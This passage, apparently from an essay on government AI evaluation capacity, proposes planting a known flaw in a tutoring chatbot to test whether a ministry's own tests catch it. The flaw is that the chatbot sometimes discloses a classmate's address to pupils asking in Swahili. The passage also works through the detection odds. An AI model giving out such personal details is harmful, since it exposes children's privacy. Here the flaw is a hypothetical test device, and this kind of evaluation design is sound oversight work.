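A more objective check is to plant a fault in the AI system. For example, the organiser builds two versions of a tutoring chatbot that are identical except that one sometimes gives out a classmate's address when pupils ask in Swahili. The organiser tells the ministry only that the concern is privacy. The ministry writes a test, runs it on both versions and says which one it would reject.

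Suppose the flawed version gives out an address in 10% of the relevant Swahili conversations. A test with 30 such conversations has a $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$ chance of catching the flaw. If the ministry writes only five in Swahili and the rest in English, the chance falls to about 41%. The result therefore depends mostly on the staff's skill in designing the test, including whether they thought of the right language and wrote enough items in it.

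The sound version again helps catch tests that are too strict, because a test that fails both chatbots hasn't found the flaw. The organiser should plant several different flaws, at least one of them suggested by the participating country. Otherwise the exercise would only show whether a ministry can anticipate what a large institute worries about. Real flaws may be subtler than planted ones, so a pass doesn't guarantee the ministry's next test will work. But a ministry that misses several obvious planted flaws probably isn't ready to rely on its own tests.

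None of this shows whether a government can keep testing without help. To check that, the organiser could return a year later with a new model and ask the ministry to use its own accounts and budget to repeat one of its own tests, update any items that are no longer useful and publish the results. The check would be more informative if the programmer who wrote the test had left by then.
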